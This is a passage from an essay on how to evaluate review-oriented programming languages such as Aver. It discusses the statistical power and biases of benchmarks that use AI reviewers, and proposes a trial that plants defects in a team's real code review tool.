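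Aver has a benchmark called intent-trace. Aver's README describes it in one line, as a comparison of Aver's legibility with that of Python variants across 108 AI-reviewed code changes, and doesn't give the result. If the 108 reviews were divided evenly between Aver and two Python variants, each would have 36, which is enough to detect a rise from 50 to 80 per cent but not a much smaller one. If the same changes appeared in all three forms, there would be only 36 different changes, though the comparison would be fairer.

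Aver's author also publishes the benchmark, as the link in Aver shows. He may have unintentionally chosen changes that suit the language, because someone who designs a language around missing intent will naturally think of defects it causes. The AI reviewers may have been biased toward Python, since they were trained on enormous amounts of it and hardly any Aver. The number 108 doesn't show which bias was stronger.

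AI reviewers are useful for such tests because they are cheap to run hundreds of times. They can also help identify planted defects that are too easy, since a defect that every reviewer finds in both versions can't be used to measure the feature's effect. But their results may not carry over to people. Gemma checked each function several times, equally thoroughly, whereas a person might stop reading closely after the third. A feature that reduces how much there is to read could therefore help people more than it helps a model, while added repetitive text could make people's reviews worse without affecting the model's.

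A designer who wants to test a language with AI reviewers instead of people should first run one experiment with both. If the features that help the model also help people by a similar amount, later tests could use the model alone. The result would apply only to the model and the kinds of features tested.

### Human reviewers and agent-written code

None of these four tests measured how many defects people find in agent-written code in a language made for review, and possibly no published trial has. The nearest studies of AI-assisted work measure other things. In an experiment from late 2024, Borg (2025) found that AI assistants cut the median time to complete a task by 30.7 per cent but did not significantly change a code quality score. A change can score well on quality and still send an account number to the wrong host, so results like these don't show what a reviewer would miss.

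The four tests also share a weakness: each researcher had designed the language, program or conventions being tested. The results could still be right, but an independent team should choose the defects for the next trial and publish its main measure and predictions before starting. Kwon wrote down four predictions in advance and two were wrong, which readers would probably never have learned otherwise.

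Unfamiliarity is harder to deal with. Participants who learned Aver that morning may miss a defect because they are still working out how `match` behaves. A feature that takes a week to get used to could fail in a two-hour experiment and still help someone who uses it every day. Conversely, reviewers may notice a label during the experiment but overlook it after a hundred pull requests.

A team that already uses such a language could run the trial in its own review tool. The tool would show or hide the effect labels at random for each real change, and the team would compare how long reviews took and what reviewers reported. With the reviewers' general consent, the tool would occasionally include a planted defect and block that change from being merged even if someone approved it. At four planted defects per reviewer per month, ten reviewers would produce 120 judgements in a quarter, fewer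 than the 180 needed to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of defects caught. Allowing for repeated judgements by the same ten people would raise that requirement further, so several teams would have to pool their results.
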